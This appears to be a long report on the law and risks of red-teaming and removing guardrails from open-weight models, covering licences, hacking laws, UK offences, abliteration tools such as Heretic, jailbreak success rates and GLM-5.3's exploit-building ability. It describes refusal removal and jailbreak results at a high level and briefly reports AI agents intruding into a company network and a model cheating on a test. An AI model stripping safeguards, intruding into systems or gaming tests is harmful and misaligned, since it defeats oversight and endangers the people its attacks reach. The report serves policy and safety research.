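To stop a tester in court under a model licence, a developer must rely on either copyright in the weights or a contract with the tester, and both are uncertain. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, conclude that many of the "responsible AI" restrictions in open-weight licences are probably unenforceable in the United States. If they are right, guardrail clauses may be hard to enforce, but some tests could still be unlawful because the laws on computer intrusion and illegal images also bind people who never agreed to a licence.

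### Whether copyright protects weights

Copyright would serve a developer best because it binds everyone. A person who copies or adapts a protected work without permission infringes the copyright, even if they have never seen the licence.

A developer can't use copyright to enforce every term in its licence. American courts treat some terms as conditions on the permission to copy, and a user who ignores one may infringe the copyright. They treat others as promises, and breaking one is only a breach of contract. Courts have also asked whether the term relates to something copyright controls, such as copying or adapting. Fine-tuning a model until it stops refusing produces an adapted copy, so the developer might be able to enforce a ban on it through copyright. Typing a jailbreak into an unaltered model doesn't adapt it, so the developer would probably have to sue for breach of contract.

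All this assumes that copyright protects the weights, which Henderson and Lemley doubt. The US Copyright Office registers a work only if a human exercised creative control over it. In its 2023 guidance on AI, the Office compared a prompt to instructions for a commissioned artist, because the user describes what they want and the machine determines how to produce it. Henderson and Lemley think the same applies to training, because engineers choose the data and the method but not the billions of numbers that result. American copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are arguably a procedure for turning an input into an output.

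A developer could reply that courts protect compiled software even though no programmer typed its ones and zeros. Henderson and Lemley answer that a compiler translates code a person wrote, whereas weights have no human-written original.

The developer might instead claim rights in its collection of training data. American law protects a collection only if someone selected or arranged its contents creatively, and gathering whatever is available on the internet probably doesn't meet that standard. The developer could also argue that the model contains memorised text that the developer owns. But AI companies have good reason to avoid that argument in court, because authors who sue them make much the same one. In one such case, according to Knowing Machines' *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge rejected the claim that Meta's LLaMA models were themselves infringing adaptations of the authors' books. The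 decision concerned the authors' rights in their books and didn't settle whether Meta has any rights in the weights.

Copyright probably does protect the program that runs a model. This helps the developer little, because many other programs can load the same weights.

Henderson and Lemley predicted in December 2024 how courts would rule, and a court could disagree. They cite scholars who have raised similar doubts about Canadian and EU law. A developer might do better in the EU, which has a separate database right that the United States lacks, but the developer would first have to show that a file of weights counts as a database.

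### Whether the tester agreed to anything

A contract binds only the people who made it. American courts set a low standard for agreement online. Most require a website to give reasonable notice of its terms, and a conspicuous link can be enough. People who download Llama from Meta's official pages have to click to accept the licence, so they would struggle to deny agreeing to it.

Many testers get their copy of a model from someone other than its developer. Henderson and Lemley note that people regularly re-upload models with the licence changed or missing, and that some sites let visitors use a model without showing them any terms. If someone passes on a Gemma model without Google's restrictions, Google may have a claim against that person, but the recipient has not agreed to any terms.

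A tester's legal position therefore depends on where she got the weights as well as on whether copyright protects them.

| How she got the weights | If copyright protects them | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| From the developer, after accepting the licence | Breaking a term may infringe the copyright, breach the contract, or both | The developer has only a contract claim, which copyright law may override |
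| From a re-upload that showed no terms | She may infringe the copyright without having agreed to anything | The developer probably has no claim on either basis |

A contract claim is also less useful to the developer. Courts usually award compensation for the loss a breach caused, and a private experiment on the tester's own computer causes the developer no obvious loss. The developer could ask a court to order the tester to stop, but would first have to find out about the experiment.

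### When copyright law overrides a contract

In the United States, contract law is mainly state law and copyright law is mainly federal. Under a rule called preemption, federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that amount to copyright under another name. Without this rule, a company could use a contract to control material that Congress deliberately left free for everyone. Preemption matters for weights because it can apply to material that copyright doesn't protect.

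Courts disagree about whether a contract can fall outside the rule. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court enforced the licence on a database of telephone listings. It reasoned that contract rights are not equivalent to copyright, because a contract binds only its parties and copyright binds everyone. Many courts have followed that decision. A developer that sued in one of those courts could have an enforceable contract over weights it does not own.

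The federal appeals court in New York took a different view in 2022. The website Genius had published transcriptions of song lyrics and accused Google of copying them in breach of the site's terms of service. Genius didn't own the lyrics, so it couldn't sue for copyright infringement. The court rejected its contract claim because Genius was trying to control copying, which copyright law already governs.

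Henderson and Lemley say the appeals court for Ohio and its neighbours is on the same side as New York's, and that the one covering California "perhaps" is too. California matters most here because Meta's Llama licences send disputes to the state's courts.

The answer may also differ from clause to clause. A ban on publishing altered weights resembles copyright, which gives owners control over adaptation and distribution, but a ban on using the model to harass someone does not. A court that took the New York view might therefore refuse to enforce a ban on removing guardrails, even if the developer considers it a safety measure, and still enforce a ban on harmful uses.

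Uncertainty about the law does not protect a researcher much, because she may have a good chance of winning a lawsuit and still be unable to afford one. Henderson and Lemley argue against enforcing such terms partly because the terms deter good-faith research. They accept that developers would then have fewer ways to stop harmful uses, and want legislatures to forbid those uses directly. San Francisco's City Attorney has already relied on California law, instead of a model licence, to sue operators of websites that used altered open models to make intimate images of people without their consent.

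### Meta's notice to the Heretic project

Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2024 that they knew of no developer that had sued to enforce responsible-use terms. In 2023, Meta sent copyright complaints to sites that hosted its leaked LLaMA model, but gave up as copies spread and recipients contested the complaints.

In May 2026 a firm representing Meta reportedly sent a legal notice to Heretic, the project behind Philipp Emanuel Weidmann's tool for removing guardrails. Heretic then reportedly removed its altered copies of Meta's Llama models. Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*, which reposts a Reddit post, reports both the notice and the removal. AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response* adds that the notice came by email and that Heretic removed the models from the repositories it controlled. Both websites are minor and seem to rely on Heretic's own announcement,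 so they don't independently confirm each other.

Meta's legal argument is unclear. AI Productivity reported in *Meta Sends Legal Notice to Heretic, an Open-Source LLM Project* that the specific claims had not become fully public, and guessed that they concerned the Llama licence. Even if they did, Meta might have been relying on a term other than a guardrail clause, such as the requirement, introduced with Llama 3.1, that the names of derivative models begin with "Llama".

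If the reports are accurate, a letter was enough to make the project withdraw its models, without a court deciding whether Meta owned the weights or whether Heretic had agreed to anything. The withdrawal is therefore weak evidence about the law, though it is better evidence of how a volunteer project responds to a large company's lawyers. The reported removal would not have affected copies others had already downloaded.

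### How the EU treats licences that restrict use

The EU's AI Act gives developers a modest reason to keep their licences permissive, because it exempts providers of free and open-source general-purpose models from some duties. An exempt provider doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. If it is based outside the EU, it also doesn't have to appoint a representative there. It must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data.

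To qualify, the provider must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, and must not charge for the model. The licence must let people access, use, modify and redistribute it. In its guidelines on the Act, the European Commission (2025) gives examples of terms that disqualify a licence, including limiting the model to research and requiring a separate licence once a product passes a certain number of users. Meta's Llama 4 licence has such a threshold, at 700 million monthly users, so it seems to fail regardless of its guardrail clause.

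The Commission allows an open-source licence to restrict use in areas where the model would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. The restriction must be proportionate to the risk and must not unfairly target particular groups. A licence that forbids weapons development could therefore qualify as open source under the AI Act even though it fails the Open Source Initiative's stricter definition.

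A guardrail clause is harder to fit within this allowance for safety terms, which refers to restrictions on use in particular applications or domains. The clause restricts what people may do to the weights themselves, and the Commission describes the freedom to modify as the right of anyone to alter the model "without any payment requirements or other restrictions". A developer could argue that the clause should be allowed too because it prevents dangerous uses. But on a plain reading of the guidelines, a blanket ban on removing guardrails puts the exemption at risk, and a ban on specific dangerous uses is safer.

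The incentive is limited because a provider that loses the exemption may still publish its weights under the same licence if it prepares the paperwork. The exemption also doesn't cover models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, which include the most capable ones. Their developers must meet the documentation duties however open the licence is, so they gain nothing under this rule by dropping a guardrail clause.

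The guidelines could also affect testers who publish altered models, because someone who modifies a general-purpose model can become the provider of the new version. The new provider has to document only the changes. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the altered one does too, and the new provider has to notify the Commission.

### Breaking into a computer and breaking a lock

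The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, forbids people to access a computer without authorisation or to go beyond the access they have. A tester who jailbreaks downloaded weights on her own laptop has all the authorisation the Act requires, though she may be breaking the model's licence.

Testing a hosted model means using someone else's computer, so the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act can apply. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorized access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they use permitted access for a forbidden purpose. This helps a tester who has a valid account and sends hostile prompts through the ordinary chat window. Her position is weaker once the provider has banned her. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company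 broke the Act by continuing to access Facebook's computers after Facebook told it to stop. A tester who opens a new account after a ban could face a similar accusation.

Running a model locally does not fully protect a tester in law if the test reaches other people's machines. If she finds a jailbreak on an open model and then tries it on a hosted one, she is using the provider's computers. She may also give a model without guardrails an internet connection and hacking tools. If it breaks into a company's network, as OpenAI's agents reportedly did to Hugging Face in July 2026, the intrusion is on someone else's machines even though the weights are on hers. A tester who rents a cloud server also has to follow the cloud company's rules.

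A separate American law, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, forbids people to bypass technical measures that control access to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a film. A trained refusal seems unlikely to count as such a measure, because the tester already has the complete file. Getting past the refusal produces an answer the model wouldn't otherwise give, but it doesn't provide access to the weights. The weights may also not be a copyrighted work. The developer would have a stronger case if it had distributed the weights in encrypted form and the tester had broken the encryption.

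Henderson and Lemley conclude that neither law is likely to help developers enforce their terms. Researchers have still worried about section 1201, and some asked the government for protection from it.

### What the Copyright Office decided in 2024

Every three years, the US Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions from section 1201. In the round that ended in October 2024, AI researchers asked for one covering research into the "trustworthiness" of AI systems. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, this included studying biased, sexually explicit or copyright-infringing outputs.

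The final rule in the Federal Register (2024) explains that applicants had to show that section 1201 was interfering with lawful uses of copyrighted works. Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, found that the researchers' difficulties came from the companies that control online platforms. She concluded that an exemption "would not ameliorate their concerns", as Levy reports in *Copyright Office Rejects Hacking Exemption for AI Bias Research*. An exemption from section 1201 would not stop a company from closing a researcher's account. The Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, adopted Perlmutter's recommendations in full.

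The refusal did not make AI safety research illegal. An official told IPWatchdog that the decision was not a statement about the policy behind the research, which wasn't "within the scope of 1201" (*Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024). Perlmutter called the trustworthiness of AI important and suggested that Congress or another agency might be better placed to address it. According to Law360, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on telecommunications policy, had made a different recommendation.

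Perlmutter's reasoning is somewhat reassuring for people who test downloaded models. If the main obstacle is a platform's control over its users, someone who runs the weights herself largely avoids it. But the decision didn't establish that section 1201 never applies to a model's guardrails, and no AI exemption protects a researcher who does break a technical lock. The next round of exemption rulemaking should finish in 2027.

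### Safe harbours

If neither the courts nor the Copyright Office will promise to protect researchers, developers could offer that protection themselves. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to make two voluntary commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to take legal action over good-faith research in the public interest, as long as the researchers followed established practices for disclosing security flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also promise not to close their accounts for such research.

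Longpre and colleagues' most important condition for the legal promise was that a company could not decide what counts as good faith however it liked. At the time, Meta and Anthropic each reserved that decision to their own "sole discretion". Such a promise gives little protection to a researcher whose results embarrass the company, because the company can withdraw it when she needs it most.

Researchers have some reason to fear reprisals. The *Coin Flip* study left out hosted models partly because of account suspensions. In September 2024, Ars Technica reported that OpenAI was threatening to ban users who probed how one of its models reasoned. These examples show that testers risk losing access, but they are not evidence that companies often sue researchers. A promise not to close accounts may matter more in daily practice than a promise not to sue.

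Someone running a local copy has no account to lose, so she doesn't need much of the proposal. But she could still face a claim under the licence, and a host such as Hugging Face could remove her altered model after a complaint. The legal safe harbour would help her if the developer adapted it to the way people obtain and share weights.

To be useful, a version for open-weight licences would have to settle several points:

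- It would name the acts it permits, including removing refusals from a private copy. A general promise to welcome "security research" would leave a tester guessing whether the guardrail clause still applied.
- The tester would keep her licence. Some licences can end when a user breaks a term, so a promise not to sue for damages would not be enough.
- Other researchers could receive the altered weights to check the findings, on condition that they stored them securely and did not publish them.
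- The promise would cover people who got their copy from a third party, and the developer would not be able to cancel it for research already under way.
- A tester could publish after a fixed period even if the developer never replied. Moonshot's silence after Mindgard reported its Kimi jailbreak shows why.
- Someone other than the developer would decide disputes about good faith.

Because the developer can't watch the tests, the conditions would have to cover things others can check later, such as how she stored the weights and what she published.

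One developer's promise also wouldn't bind another. NVIDIA could promise not to sue people who test its Gemma-based safety filter, but Google's terms would still apply to the same model. No company can promise that a tester won't be prosecuted. A permissive licence such as Apache 2.0 already gives testers most of what a safe harbour would, but it can't rule out prosecution either.

### Illegal material and authorised testers

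Some material is illegal to create or possess even for a researcher who wants to prevent its spread. Sexual images of children are the clearest case. In Britain it is a crime to make or possess them even if a computer generated them, according to the UK government's factsheet on the Crime and Policing Act 2026 (2026). A tester who asks an image model for such a picture to see whether it will refuse may commit an offence if the model produces one. In *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025), the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes such images, described this as an obstacle to testing AI products.

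Parliament has gone further by criminalising the tools as well as the images. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which applies to England and Wales, makes it an offence to make or adapt anything for use in creating sexual images of children, or to possess or supply such a thing. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. A "thing" includes a program and information in electronic form, which would cover a file of weights. Similar sections apply to Scotland and Northern Ireland. These offences were not in force when the Act passed and needed a further step to bring them in.

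The government says the offence targets people who optimise models to make abuse images and will not criminalise AI developers. Removing a language model's refusals for a general security test doesn't seem to fit that description. The risk would be much greater for someone who trained an image generator on a narrow set of sexual material to test whether its safeguards would fail. The offence depends partly on what someone adapted the model to do, so a tester would be wise to record the experiment's purpose and design beforehand.

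The Act has defences for the intelligence agencies, for the communications regulator Ofcom, and for people who received such a tool without asking for it and didn't keep it for an unreasonable time. It also protects anyone who can prove that they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime. An independent researcher might argue that testing a model's safeguards prevents crime, but she would have to prove this as a defendant in a criminal trial. Elsewhere in the Act, Parliament allowed a broader defence that the offence for image generators lacks. A person in Scotland who possesses written guidance on creating abuse images can defend themselves by proving a "legitimate reason" for having it.

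To make testing possible, Parliament let ministers create a defence for people they authorise. Section 111 of the Act covers tests of whether a technology can produce prohibited material and investigations into whether someone adapted it to do so. The section came into force on 29 June 2026, but it protects nobody until ministers make regulations and authorise testers. Ministers may attach conditions to an authorisation, charge for it or withdraw it, and the regulations may make it a crime to break a condition.

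The government first planned a power limited to testing for child abuse material. Hanson (2025), a minister, explained in his *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that the new version would also cover extreme pornography and intimate images made or shared without consent. The final list of offences includes possessing a "paedophile manual", so a language model's text answer could be illegal too. According to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), ministers would be able to authorise AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation.

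Under this arrangement, legal permission depends on the tester, not on the model's licence. Someone who downloads a model under Apache 2.0 has the developer's permission to alter it in any way, but needs the government's authorisation to rely on the new defence. A hobbyist is unlikely to get that authorisation. Anyone without it can still test a model's other guardrails, but should exclude all requests for sexual images of children, even if that leaves a gap in the results.

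British law is less strict about some other dangerous material. The Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect information likely to be useful to a terrorist, which could include a model's bomb-making instructions. But it allows a defence of reasonable excuse, which can include academic research. A university team that jailbreaks a model and stores the answers securely has a recognised defence. An independent tester would have to persuade a court that the work counted as research, or that she had another good reason to keep the answers.

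## How the same access is misused, and how much misuse it adds

Anyone can make the same changes to a downloaded model that a researcher can, and thousands of models with their guardrails removed are now free to download. It is much less clear how much harm these models have caused, because people who run a model on their own machines leave no record with its developer, and many of them have lawful reasons for wanting a model that doesn't refuse. How much harm open weights add also depends on what the same people could have done with a hosted chatbot, a search engine or their own skill.

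### How many altered models there are

Hugging Face listed over 6,000 "abliterated" models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News. Abliteration is only one type of guardrail removal, but the research consortium NCITE found that it was the most common type on the site. The same month, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann claimed in comments to the Financial Times that people had used Heretic, his guardrail-removal tool, to make more than 3,500 models since its release in 2025. He also claimed that people had downloaded those models 13 million times, The Irish Times reports.

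These figures don't measure how many people use altered models, because one person may download a model several times and many of the models are variants of the same original. People were downloading gpt-oss-120b alone more than three million times a month, so 13 million downloads would be about four months' worth for one popular model.

Downloading an altered model is not harmful in itself. Noam Schwartz, head of the security company Alice, told NPR that models without guardrails can help catch criminals and support security research. Samuel Hunter of NCITE said police might use such a model to simulate a terrorist attack. Several people on X said they had used altered models to generate pornography, which may be legal depending on what it shows and where they live.

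### From research paper to free tool

Schwartz said that removing a model's guardrails used to be work for a senior employee at a leading AI laboratory, and that anyone with a $400 laptop can now do it. Weidmann told the Financial Times that he removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

Academic research on removing refusals came before the easy-to-use tools. In October 2023 Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish reported cutting the refusal rate of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to about 1% for less than $200. In June 2024 Arditi and colleagues described how language models represent refusal internally and showed that someone with the weights could suppress it. Other programmers turned this research into software, and Heretic later automated the work for people who had never read the papers.

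The research probably led people to build the tools sooner, but the order of events doesn't show how much sooner. Someone else might have found the same weakness, since anyone with the weights could look for it. Capable open models also became more common during these years, which gave people more reason to build such tools.

Shevlane and Dafoe asked in a 2020 paper whether publishing AI research reduces misuse. Publication informs both attackers and defenders, so the answer depends on which side gains more. Attackers gain little if they would have discovered the method anyway or lack the skill to use it. Defenders gain a lot if the finding leads them to an effective fix that they can distribute widely. Software bugs often meet these conditions because the maker can issue a patch. Shevlane and Dafoe warned against assuming that AI research does too, because some misuse of AI has no simple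 technical fix.

By these criteria, publishing a way to remove guardrails looks riskier than publishing a software bug, because developers can't reliably fix existing copies. But developers also learned from the research not to rely on refusals when deciding whether to release a model. In its worst-case tests of gpt-oss, OpenAI assumed that attackers would remove the model's refusals, and the work on filtering training data addresses the same weakness. If the researchers had not published, developers might have kept relying on a safeguard that a skilled attacker could already defeat.

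This case is harder to make for an easy-to-use tool than for a paper. Once a paper has shown that refusals can be removed, developers learn little more about the weakness from a program that automates the removal, but far more people can exploit it. The tool does help smaller teams that want to test a model or a proposed defence and can't write the software themselves. GitHub, which hosts Heretic, told the Financial Times that it allows source code that could be used to develop malware or exploits, because such code has educational value and a net benefit for security. It bans content that directly supports unlawful attacks.

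Alice did not notify Meta, Google or GitHub before it shared its findings on altered models with the Financial Times. This omission was less serious than it would be in ordinary computer security, because there was little for the companies to repair. Google called this kind of guardrail removal "a known technical challenge facing all open models".

### What people have done with altered models

The evidence of actual misuse is mostly anecdotal. The Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit, found someone in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research the explosives needed to destroy a building in the United States. Nobody has confirmed which model the person used or whether the answer was correct. The cybercrime-forum exchange about scam calls shows that criminals are interested in Heretic, but not that anyone has used it to defraud a victim.

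San Francisco's lawsuit against websites that made non-consensual intimate images provides firmer evidence that open weights have contributed to harm to real people. It is weaker evidence of harm from removing a language model's refusals, because the sites depended on image generators that people had adapted to make such images.

Tech Against Terrorism, which works to stop terrorists from exploiting technology, records cases in which AI served as an operational assistant in a real plot or attack. By July 2026 it had recorded more than 30 cases, involving at least 11 AI tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. These totals don't separate hosted models from downloaded ones, or altered models from unaltered ones, so they don't measure how much misuse open weights added. A link to a death also doesn't mean the attack would have failed without AI.

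The shortage of confirmed cases is weak evidence that altered language models are harmless. When someone plans a crime with a hosted chatbot, the provider may have a record that police can request. A local model may leave traces only on the user's computer, which investigators have to seize and search, and they must recognise what they find. Prosecutions also come months or years after the conduct. Recorded cases are therefore likely to over-represent hosted models and lag behind current use.

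### A test of what models would tell a terrorist

Because reports of crimes are so incomplete, Tech Against Terrorism also tested what help AI models would give. In the pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, published in July 2026, it graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, of which 23 were open-weight and four were hosted. The pilot covered 26 of the 152 possible terrorist misuses of AI that the organisation had listed.

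The testers asked each question once, without a jailbreak or any follow-up. They stated an openly harmful purpose, gave no purpose, or presented the request as coming from a researcher. To judge whether an answer added anything, they compared it with what a competent person could collect from the web in a similar time. This measures danger better than a refusal rate does, since a model may comply but only repeat what any search would find.

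About a third of the responses gave real help beyond what an ordinary search would provide. The models refused 57% of requests outright and answered another 15% after warning that they were dangerous. They complied with 17% of requests with a stated harmful purpose and 42% of the same requests when the user claimed to be a researcher. Fifteen of the 27 models produced at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond publicly available information.

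Models refused about 80% of questions about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about subjects such as operational security (avoiding detection). Anthropic's hosted Claude and the open-weight Falcon3, from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, ranked safest, so the hosted models did not always do better than the open ones.

Two of the 27 models were copies that outsiders had altered to remove refusals and shared on mainstream sites. They complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Two models are too few to estimate a typical rate, but the result agrees with TamperBench. More usefully, the pilot found that many unaltered models already helped when someone simply asked, so the 89% and 100% overstate how much removing guardrails adds for those requests.

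Tech Against Terrorism describes its figures as a lower bound, because a persistent user could rephrase a refused request. That is reasonable for how often the models would comply, but not for how much danger they add, because the pilot graded text and did not measure whether people with that text could carry out more of an attack.

### Working out the marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm that people could do with published weights beyond what they could already do without them. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US telecommunications agency NTIA, compares open models with other existing technologies, including closed models. Without that comparison, a government might restrict open models because of a danger that people could create just as easily with something else.

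Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out a method for the comparison in 2024. An analyst specifies the threat, works out the risk without open models, and lists the existing defences. The analyst can then look for evidence that open models add to the risk and ask how easily defenders could respond to the added risk. Phishing, in which a criminal sends a message that tricks someone into giving up a password or money, illustrates the method.

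1. **The threat.** "AI will help criminals" is too vague to measure. A usable version is that a gang runs an altered open model on its own computer to write personalised emails, and uses them to steal employees' passwords.
2. **The existing risk.** Gangs were writing phishing emails long before language models. They can copy genuine messages, hire writers or use a hosted chatbot. The chatbot may not refuse, because a request to remind staff about an expiring password looks like ordinary office work.
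3. **The existing defences.** Mail filters look for suspicious links and senders. Some companies require a physical security key as well as a password. These defences can work regardless of who or what wrote the email.
4. **The added risk.** The analyst compares the number of people the gang deceives with the altered model to the number it would deceive with the best alternative.
5. **The ease of defence.** Wider use of security keys would reduce the value of a stolen password even if the emails became perfect. Defenders could also use open models to generate examples for training mail filters.

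How much misuse an open model adds depends on what attackers could use instead. Suppose a gang sends 100,000 phishing emails a month and steals 80 passwords when people write the emails, 100 when a hosted chatbot does and 120 when an altered open model does. If the gang has access to the chatbot, the open model adds 20 stolen passwords. A study that compared the open model only with human writers would report an increase of 40, half of which the gang could have achieved with the chatbot. If security keys made nine in ten of the stolen passwords useless, the open model would add only two usable ones.

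The added number could also be negative. TamperBench found that removing guardrails sometimes damages a model, and a small model on a laptop may write worse emails than a leading chatbot. A gang might still choose the small model for privacy or to avoid losing an account. The gang would then benefit from a lower chance of getting caught, which comparing the emails would not measure.

For phishing, the evidence does not extend to the fourth step. Investigators can seldom tell from an email which model wrote it, and nobody can observe how often people use downloaded models for fraud. An experiment could compare emails from different models, but it wouldn't show which models criminals use. The claim that open weights add little to phishing is plausible because the alternatives are so good, but it is inferred rather than measured.

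NTIA concluded in July 2024 that the evidence was insufficient to show either that restrictions on open models were warranted or that they never would be. It also noted that waiting for better evidence was a problem because proof of a dangerous capability might come only after a developer had released a model that had it.

### Hosted models can be jailbroken too

Defenders of open release often reply that criminals don't need the weights because they can jailbreak a hosted model, which is partly true. WXXI News reports that people have used popular chatbots, despite the chatbots' guardrails, to plan mass violence and to generate sexual images of children. NTIA acknowledges that users can find jailbreaks for closed models online.

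But the provider of a hosted model can monitor users, ban them and repair the model, which a developer can't do for downloaded copies. The difference is therefore largely in how long the misuse can continue. A jailbreak of a hosted model may be as harmful as an altered open model on the day someone discovers it, but the provider may be able to block it, while an altered copy will still answer the same question years later. Criminals can also plan around a local copy, because no company can take it away halfway through an operation.

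Hosting gives a provider the means to reduce misuse, but a provider that doesn't use them may not add much protection. Monitoring does little against a phishing request that looks innocent, and a banned user may return with a new account. The counter-terrorism pilot also found the safeguards of hosted models shallow and uneven.

Some open models are still subject to outside control. NTIA notes that large or widely used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres. The cloud company could stop serving a customer who breaks its rules, although it may not see what the customer asks the model. Someone who runs a small model on a laptop doesn't need a cloud company, so this control doesn't apply.

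### How far open models trail hosted ones

The marginal risk also depends on whether open models can help with anything that is hard to get from hosted models. If the best open model is much weaker than a well-guarded hosted one, an attacker who wants the strongest help has to get past the provider's safeguards. As open models catch up, attackers have less need to do so.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), measured the gap in hacking ability. The institute gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and allowed five attempts at each. It also had them attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The table adds CAISI's estimate for the newer GLM-5.3, as reported in Vonk's (2026) technology blog post *Open weights,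 no brakes*.

| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable hosted models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI's combined measure | Leading US models | About 4 months |

Through most of 2025 the institute had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months. The newer range of 4 to 7 months gives defenders less time to use a leading hosted model to find and repair flaws before attackers can download a similar one. A company that takes six months to install a repair could have finished within even the shortest gap measured in 2025, but not within four months.

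The measurements are limited because AISI had fewer network simulations than short tasks, and the simulations had no active defenders. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on the simulated network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not a leading model for hacking when it came out seven months earlier. A single figure for "the gap" leaves out this variation, and these results don't cover biology or persuasion.

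Open models are also cheaper. AISI estimated that a long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker can spend the savings on more attempts, though extra attempts may not help a model that always stalls at the same step.

### GLM-5.3

The strongest evidence that open weights can add serious risk is about GLM-5.3, which Z.ai launched on 14 August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai trained it specifically to find vulnerabilities and at first planned to limit access to selected security partners. Vonk reports that Z.ai says it held back the weights for two weeks to finish safety testing and strengthen the model.

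*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's analysis published on 29 September, compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had made Mythos Preview available only to trusted defenders because it could build working cyberattacks. On a benchmark of known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. On 100 tasks drawn from open-source programs, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%.

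These differences are too small to rank the two models. The rates on the Chrome benchmark are 12.2% and 13.7%, and the margin of error on the difference is nearly five percentage points even if every attempt was independent. Anthropic treats GLM-5.3's four successes on the other 100 tasks as a sign that it crossed a threshold, because GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 solved none, but that difference could also be chance.

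Anthropic's sessions with human researchers are more persuasive. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes one in which GLM-5.3 found several unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Vonk adds that the researcher spent less than an hour on the work over a day. In another session, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turned known Chrome flaws into a working attack after 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of computing, for $20.40.

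An outside test had similar but less dramatic results. The security company Irregular ran the released model through 13 attack scenarios, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open-weight model. In a separate test of finding flaws, Irregular found that code the model remembered from training had contributed to about 80% of the successful runs it examined. Tests on public code can therefore overstate a model's ability to find new flaws. Memory probably doesn't explain the unknown browser flaws found in Anthropic's session, but one session can't show how often the model would succeed again.

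CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far but found it clearly weaker than the best US models. Vonk reports that CAISI scored GLM-5.3 at 61.1% on the Chrome benchmark and the best US model at 100%. CAISI took the best of three attempts and gave credit for partial success, whereas Anthropic counted only complete attacks, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of Z.ai's own tests. Z.ai benefits if its model looks capable, while Anthropic sells competing models and so benefits if GLM-5.3 looks dangerous.

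In Anthropic's tests, Fasano and colleagues got past the unaltered model's guardrails between 64% and 100% of the time, depending on the technique. The technique that worked 64% of the time needed only ordinary messages, and it failed against Claude. The most effective technique required changing the weights.

According to Vonk, Anthropic spent about $4,400 on computing to remove GLM-5.3's refusals and estimated that an experienced team would need about $1,200. The altered model refused between 2% and 12% of clearly harmful requests, compared with over 90% before, and did no worse on science questions. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* gives a refusal rate of 6% for the altered GLM-5.3 and 14% for the altered Flash version. Other people had put their own altered versions online within days of the release, so later users did not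 have to pay to remove the refusals themselves.

The marginal-risk steps lead to a different conclusion here than for phishing. The threat is that criminals will build attacks on software flaws that the makers don't yet know about. Few people can do this without AI, and the hosted models with similar ability were available only to approved users or refused such work. GLM-5.3 gives that ability to anyone who can run it, so Fasano and colleagues have good grounds to conclude that it significantly increases what malicious actors can do. Defence is also harder, because somebody has to find the flaw and every affected user then has to install a repair. But Anthropic ran its tests in isolated environments, so they measured what the model can do and can't show how many real attacks it has caused.

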